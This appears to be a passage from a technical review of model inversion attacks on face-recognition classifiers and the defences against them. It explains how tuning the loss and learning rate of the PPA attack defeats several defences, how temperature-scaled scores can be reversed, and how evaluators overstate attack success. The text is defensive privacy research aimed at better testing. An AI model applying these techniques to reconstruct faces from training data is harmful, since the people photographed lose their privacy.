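They changed two settings of the attack and left the target model and the generator alone. One setting was the learning rate, which controls how far the latent code moves at each step, and they raised it from 0.005 to 0.05. PPA takes 50 steps in these tests, so at the lower rate no number in the code can move by much more than about 0.25. If a defence surrounds the starting point with faces that all look slightly worse to the attacker, larger steps may move past them.

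The other change was the loss. They replaced the Poincaré distance with cross-entropy, either plain or with negative label smoothing. Cross-entropy compares the score vector with a target vector, which normally has a one for Ada and zeros for everyone else. Label smoothing with factor $\alpha$ changes the target vector to

$$q=(1-\alpha)\,e_c+\frac{\alpha}{C}\mathbf 1$$

where $e_c$ is the original vector, $C$ is the number of classes and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. With three classes and $\alpha=0.3$, Ada's target vector is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With $\alpha=-0.3$, it is 1.2, −0.1 and −0.1.

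No score can reach a target of 1.2, so the gradient never falls to zero in an attack that uses negative smoothing. The gradient is Ada's score minus her entry in the target vector. With plain cross-entropy her entry is 1, so a score of 0.999 gives a gradient of only −0.001. With negative smoothing, 530 classes and $\alpha=-0.05$, the value Smith and colleagues used, her entry is about 1.05 and the same score gives a gradient of −0.051, roughly 50 times as large.

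The table shows attack accuracy for ResNet-152 models, first with standard PPA and then with whichever of the three versions did best.

| Model | Test accuracy, FaceScrub | Attack accuracy, FaceScrub | Attack accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% → 96.9% | 45.9% → 69.5% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% → 69.2% | 34.0% → 35.9% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% → 45.9% | 28.1% → 51.3% |
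| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% → 87.3% | 9.2% → 30.2% |
| Random erasing (MIDRE) | 94.1% | 45.6% → 70.4% | 16.7% → 25.8% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% → 90.6% | 25.6% → 66.8% |
| AT-AT | 94.1% | 5.8% → 5.8% | 4.9% → 5.5% |

A real attacker has no evaluation classifier and can't tell which version did best, but could use the one with negative smoothing and the higher learning rate every time. That version beat standard PPA on 25 of the 26 ResNet-152 models.

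The changes also strengthened the attack on the undefended models, so only part of each increase comes from bypassing a defence. On FaceScrub, Trap-MID lowered attack accuracy by 42 percentage points in the standard test but by only 10 when the attacker used the best version of the attack. For negative label smoothing, the reduction shrank from 72 points to 28. TL-DMI, which trains only the network's later layers on the private photographs, kept most of its advantage. On CelebA, the reduction from negative label smoothing grew from 12 points to 34. The standard test was a poor guide to which defences worked, but some still helped.

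The same two changes helped IF-GMI less. This attack also adjusts the features inside the generator. The changes raised its accuracy against negative label smoothing from 8.7% to 53.2%, but lowered it against most of the other FaceScrub models. Yet unmodified IF-GMI reached 77.4% against random erasing, more than any version of PPA, so a defence's designer can't find the worst case by trying one improved attack.

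### What the designers had tried

Some of these defences had already faced adaptive attacks. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, proposed negative label smoothing as a defence against inversion. It cut PPA's accuracy on FaceScrub from 94.3% to 14.3%, and the model's test accuracy from 94.9% to 91.5%. They also tried attacks with other losses, learning rates and starting points but, according to Smith and colleagues, never combined cross-entropy with a higher learning rate.

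Trap-MID trains the model to respond to a hidden pattern for each person. Any image containing Ada's pattern gets the label Ada, whoever it shows, so the attack tends to find the pattern instead of her face. Its designers tested it against attackers with varying knowledge of the patterns, but Smith and colleagues' attack reached 87.3% without any. In tests by MIDRE's designers, erasing parts of the candidate faces didn't help attackers.

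These tests looked for attackers who understood the defence. The more damaging attacker just tuned an ordinary attack until it worked.

### Confident about strangers

Struppek and colleagues used a network that sorts points on a plane into three classes to illustrate how negative label smoothing stalls an attack. The attacker takes a point from one class and moves it until the network is 95% confident that it belongs to another. With ordinary labels, the attack took 763 steps, and the point ended 3.23 units from the nearest real example of its new class. With positive smoothing ($\alpha=0.05$), the attack took 3,113 steps, but the point ended only 0.65 units away. With negative smoothing ($\alpha=-0.05$), the network was highly confident almost everywhere, so the attack finished in 53 steps, with the point just across the boundary and far from any real example.

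Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in face classifiers in November 2026 and named it false certainty. They tested each model on faces of people it had not been trained to recognise. The average top score was 0.42 for an undefended FaceScrub model, 0.60 for BiDO, 0.88 for MIDRE and 0.90 for negative label smoothing. They also trained eight versions of each defence with different settings. Versions that gave higher top scores to these faces resisted PPA better, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96.

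PPA starts from generated faces of strangers and adjusts them to raise the model's score for Ada. With an undefended model, the score rises gradually as the face comes to look more like her, but with these three defences it approaches 1.0 while the face still looks like someone else. The gradient then shrinks and the face stops improving, an effect Zhang and colleagues call premature saturation.

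This protection increases false matches. Suppose an operator sets a face-recognition system's threshold to accept 95% of photographs of the people on its list. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the undefended model would also have matched 19% of strangers to a name on the list, and the model with negative label smoothing would have matched 98%.

False certainty can't be the whole explanation, though. BiDO+, a later version of BiDO, trains on extra photographs of strangers. This lowered the average score for them from 0.60 to 0.22, but PPA's accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 52.4%. TL-DMI also resisted PPA well, although its average score was only 0.48.

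### Changing the temperature

Softening a defended model's scores with temperature scaling raised attack accuracy to 84%, as described earlier. Zhang and colleagues also sharpened an undefended model's scores with a temperature below 1. This raised the model's average confidence about strangers from 0.38 to 0.94 and lowered PPA's accuracy from 90% to 56%, without changing the labels.

An operator could do this at query time and would then have a very simple confidence mask. But an attacker who receives the full scores and knows the temperature can undo it, as with a language model's probabilities. If $o_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the service returns a score $p_i$ with

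$$\log p_i=\frac{o_i}{T}-\log\sum_j e^{o_j/T}$$

The last term is the same for every class, so multiplying the log scores by $T$ gives the logits up to a constant. The softmax ignores constants, and the original scores are therefore

$$\frac{p_i^{\,T}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,T}}$$

With a temperature of 0.5, Ada's logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 8, 4 and 2, and the service returns 0.9796, 0.0179 and 0.0024. The attacker raises each number to the power 0.5, which gives 0.990, 0.134 and 0.049, then divides each of these by their sum. This recovers 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the scores the operator meant to hide.

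An attacker who doesn't know the temperature can still use the logarithms of the scores, because the differences between them are proportional to the differences between the logits. The operator could prevent this by rounding the scores. To two decimal places they are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00, and nobody can recover Cleo's, but much of the protection then comes from the rounding.

Another reason for caution is that the temperature experiments may provide little evidence about whether high confidence stalls the search. Zhang and colleagues report that they ran PPA with its default loss, which divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143, and so do logits of 8, 4 and 2. The temperature cancels out, so it shouldn't affect the optimisation and could affect only the two rounds in which PPA selects faces by their scores. If so, the experiments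 show that distorted scores can ruin the selection, but the evidence for premature saturation rests on the recorded paths of the attacks.

### Erasing and blending the training photographs

MIDRE, the training-time defence in *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, blanks out a randomly placed square covering at least 10% of a training photograph each time the model trains on it. According to the paper, the attack then reconstructs something closer to the damaged photographs than to the whole faces. In one test, erasing 40% of each picture cut attack accuracy from 88.7% to 27.8% and raised the model's test accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

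An experiment in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) casts doubt on whether hiding parts of a photograph protects the person in it. They permanently deleted more than 97% of the pixels in every FaceScrub photograph, then trained a ResNet-152 that reached a test accuracy of 91.0%. PPA's accuracy was 59.2% against this model and 63.4% against an undefended model with a similar test accuracy (91.7%). The remaining pixels were evidently enough to guide the attack, and the generator could supply the rest of the face.

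Mixup blends two training photographs and their labels in the same proportions:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,\qquad \lambda\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup because it resists inversion without making the model falsely certain. Mixup blends training pictures and their labels, so a picture that is 70% Ada and 30% Ben gets the label "70% Ada, 30% Ben". On FaceScrub, it cut the PPA attack's accuracy to 10.9% and lowered the model's average score for strangers from 0.42 to 0.27. Soft labels alone didn't hinder PPA. With ordinary label smoothing, its accuracy was 86.3%, about the same as with no defence.

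Smith and colleagues' figures for Mixup look very different, at 48.8% with standard PPA and 90.6% with the best version. But the two teams tested different amounts of blending. About 48% of the blends are at least nine-tenths one photograph at Smith and colleagues' setting of $\alpha=0.4$, compared with only about 3% at Zhang and colleagues' $\alpha=2.5$. The stronger blending probably explains much of the gap between 48.8% and Zhang and colleagues' 10.9%, since both figures come from standard PPA.

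The results don't contradict each other, because neither study tested the modified attack against the stronger Mixup. There are good reasons to expect it to do better than 10.9%. Zhang and colleagues found that Mixup left the attacker with smaller gradients. The modified attack uses a loss that keeps its gradient and a higher learning rate, and both might compensate for that. They also tested PPDG, which reached 12.3%, but PPDG builds on PPA and uses the same loss, so its result can't replace the missing test. Until someone runs that test, the 10.9% reflects standard PPA's difficulties more than Mixup's privacy.

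### What counts as a likeness

Attack accuracy also depends on the classifier used to evaluate the portraits. A classifier can recognise people by visible features, such as the shape of the nose, or by patterns too faint for people to see that occur more often in photographs of one person than another. Researchers call these faint patterns non-robust features because a tiny change to the image can erase or reverse them. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to mislead it, makes the model rely more on the visible, robust features.

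Smith and colleagues trained a second Inception-v3 in this way. It labelled 93.3% of ordinary FaceScrub photographs correctly, compared with 96.9% for the standard model. They used both classifiers to score the same portraits from standard PPA. The last column gives the FaceNet distance; a smaller distance means a closer likeness.

| Target model | Standard evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator | FaceNet distance |
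|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Mixup | 48.8% | 33.1% | 0.932 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 23.2% | 0.980 |
| Milder adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Stronger adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

The scores move in both directions because the evaluators respond to different features. A portrait made with an ordinary model may contain faint patterns that lead the standard evaluator to count it as a match but have no effect on the other evaluator. A portrait made with an adversarially trained model may show the right nose and jaw but lack those patterns, so the standard evaluator doesn't count it as a match.

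Each evaluator may instead give higher scores to portraits from models trained the way it was. FaceNet, which was not used in either kind of training, also ranked the portraits from the milder adversarially trained model best, as the new evaluator did. But it placed portraits from the stronger model slightly further from the real photographs than those from the undefended model. The jump from 43% to 90% therefore probably overstates how recognisable the stronger model's portraits are. Smith and colleagues do not treat either evaluator's scores as definitive.

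Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, argue that the standard evaluator greatly overstates the success of attacks in general. They gave each portrait to Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model that accepts images, with four real photographs of the target, and asked whether the portrait showed the same person. When they used a real photograph in place of the portrait, Gemini accepted 93.8% of those that showed the target and rejected 95.6% of those that didn't. It accepted 30.3% of the portraits that PPA made from an undefended ResNet-152, while the standard evaluator accepted 86.8%.

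Ho and colleagues' explanation is that many portraits are adversarial examples. The attack optimises an image until one classifier gives it the right label, and such images often fool other classifiers trained on the same data. In a test with a ResNet-18, the standard evaluator accepted 89% of the portraits that Gemini had rejected, but under 1% of photographs of strangers with randomly assigned names. The comparison is a little unfair, since a rejected portrait may still look more like the target than a random stranger does. Even so, a large share of the portraits that the standard evaluator accepts would probably not help anyone identify a person.

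This doesn't cancel out the effect of weak attacks, because the two errors affect different models to different degrees. Smith and colleagues' main result also holds with a different evaluator, which shows that the portraits really did improve. When the attack used negative smoothing and the higher learning rate, its accuracy against the model trained with negative label smoothing rose from 6.9% to 47.6%, as measured by the adversarially trained evaluator, and the FaceNet distance fell from 1.217 to 0.796.

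### Does robustness make a model easier to invert?

Torp and colleagues propose that models are vulnerable to inversion because they depend on visible features. If a model recognises Ada by the shape of her face, an attack can recover that shape, but if it relies on invisible patterns, the attack recovers patterns that mean nothing to a person.

Torp and colleagues tested this on 18 models that had no defence or one of three training-time defences, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI. They measured each model's robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy on inputs altered to mislead it, for three sizes of alteration. A formula using these three figures and test accuracy predicted PPA's accuracy with a pseudo-R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Models with lower robust accuracy generally leaked less. However, a formula with four predictors can fit 18 points quite well by chance. The study also excluded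 defences that work by disrupting the attacker's gradients.

Torp and colleagues also ran an experiment to test cause and effect. Their method, AT-AT, reverses adversarial training. It alters a photograph of Ada very slightly until the model classifies it as Ben, then trains the model to label the altered photograph "Ben". This teaches the model to rely on the faint patterns. They trained ten ResNet-152s, half of them with AT-AT, which reduced PPA's accuracy from 84% to 6.5%.

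AT-AT is also the one method in Smith and colleagues' study that the modified attacks hardly affected, but it leaves the model extremely fragile. On FaceScrub, changes of 0.00001 per pixel value, hundreds of times smaller than one brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph, cut the model's accuracy from 94.1% to 11.9%.

When Smith and colleagues applied the published formula to 32 models outside the original group, the fit dropped to 0.32. Refitting the formula on 16 models raised the fit on the same 32 to 0.60, and using the best attack and the adversarially trained evaluator raised it to 0.74, with a typical error of 16 percentage points. This supports a general link between robustness and leakage, but part of the improvement may be circular, because the new evaluator gives higher scores to portraits from adversarially trained models, which are also the most robust in the group.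 Mixup may also be an exception. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its stronger version lowered the FaceScrub ResNet-152's robust accuracy by only nine points at a change size of 0.0005, while AT-AT removed all 85.

Another experiment by Torp and colleagues shows most plainly that a failed inversion doesn't make the training data safe. They gave the FaceScrub photographs random labels and trained a model until it had memorised 99.6% of them. PPA produced nothing useful, with a FaceNet distance of 1.249 compared with 0.768 for a normal model. They conclude that memorisation doesn't cause inversion, but each random class contained photographs of many different people, so there was no typical face to reconstruct. The model had still memorised the photographs, so someone who held one of them and knew its assigned label could be almost certain that it had been in the training set.

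### A tension for randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes the label insensitive to small changes in the input, which deprives a label-only attacker of information. If robustness does increase leakage, the same property may make the gradients more useful to an attacker who can compute them.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, changed pictures step by step to raise the logit of a chosen ImageNet class. With an ordinary network, the pictures only became grainy. When they used a smoothed network ($\sigma=0.5$) and averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step, the pictures took on recognisable features of the class. The method tended to draw one coherent object with more noise and scattered pieces of it with less.

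*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) suggests that this happens because such models resist changes that make an image less realistic, so their gradients mostly point towards realistic changes. These are the changes a face generator can make. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* reports that a model is easier to invert when its gradients line up with the images the generator can produce.

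None of these experiments inverted a smoothed face classifier, and alignment isn't enough to predict leakage. Smith and colleagues measured alignment in their own models and found that it explained under 10% of the variation in leakage among the 32 held-out models. The gradients of the model with negative label smoothing visibly traced eyes, noses and mouths, while standard PPA scored 10.5%.

The risk also depends on how the operator adds the smoothing. Noise added at query time gives nothing new to an attacker who holds the weights, because that attacker can already add noise to any model and average the gradients. But operators who want acceptable accuracy will usually retrain on noisy photographs, as Kaur and colleagues did in their main experiments, and this changes the weights. The retrained model might protect people better while the weights stay secret, but expose people more if someone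 steals the weights. A service that returns average scores over noisy copies of the input could give a black-box attacker some of the same advantage, because the attacker could estimate the smoothed gradient from those scores.

### Tests that the query-time defences would need to pass

An adaptive test should let the attacker choose the loss, the step size and the number of steps separately for each defended model. It should report the best result from several different attacks, and people or a system that never trained on the private photographs should check the reconstructed portraits. Passing would still be only provisional evidence that the private information is safe, as negative label smoothing shows.

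A test of top-k release should include an attacker who trains a local copy of the model on the shortened answers, then runs a tuned white-box attack on the copy. During training, the attacker shouldn't treat a missing score as zero, because the attacker knows only that it lies between zero and the lowest score returned. The test should use the service's real query limit and report separate results for people whose labels rarely come up, since an average could hide their exposure. It should also cover every setting that clients can change, in case one of them reveals the missing scores.

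To test confidence masking, the attacker should use the masked scores unchanged, round them, undo any step with a known formula, and train a decoder or a local copy of the model on them. The attacker should also run BREP or LOKT on the labels alone. The mask should be judged by the most successful of these attempts. If it never changes a label, it passes when that attempt does no better than the best attack on a service that returns only labels. Masks that change some labels, such as Stealthy Shield, need a further test in which the attacker changes the input enough between queries to get a new random choice each time.

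Input-transformation ensembles need to be tested against LOKT and against a version of BREP adjusted to the smoothing. *Robust Privacy* includes neither test. If the operator retrained the model, a white-box attack on the new weights, with and without noise, would show whether retraining had made them reveal more private information.

The comparison should also include an undefended model with the same test accuracy as the defended one. When Torp and colleagues stopped training an undefended ResNet-152 early, its test accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.7%, and PPA's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 63.4%. An ensemble that lowers accuracy for clients by four points has to reduce the attack's accuracy by more than early stopping did.
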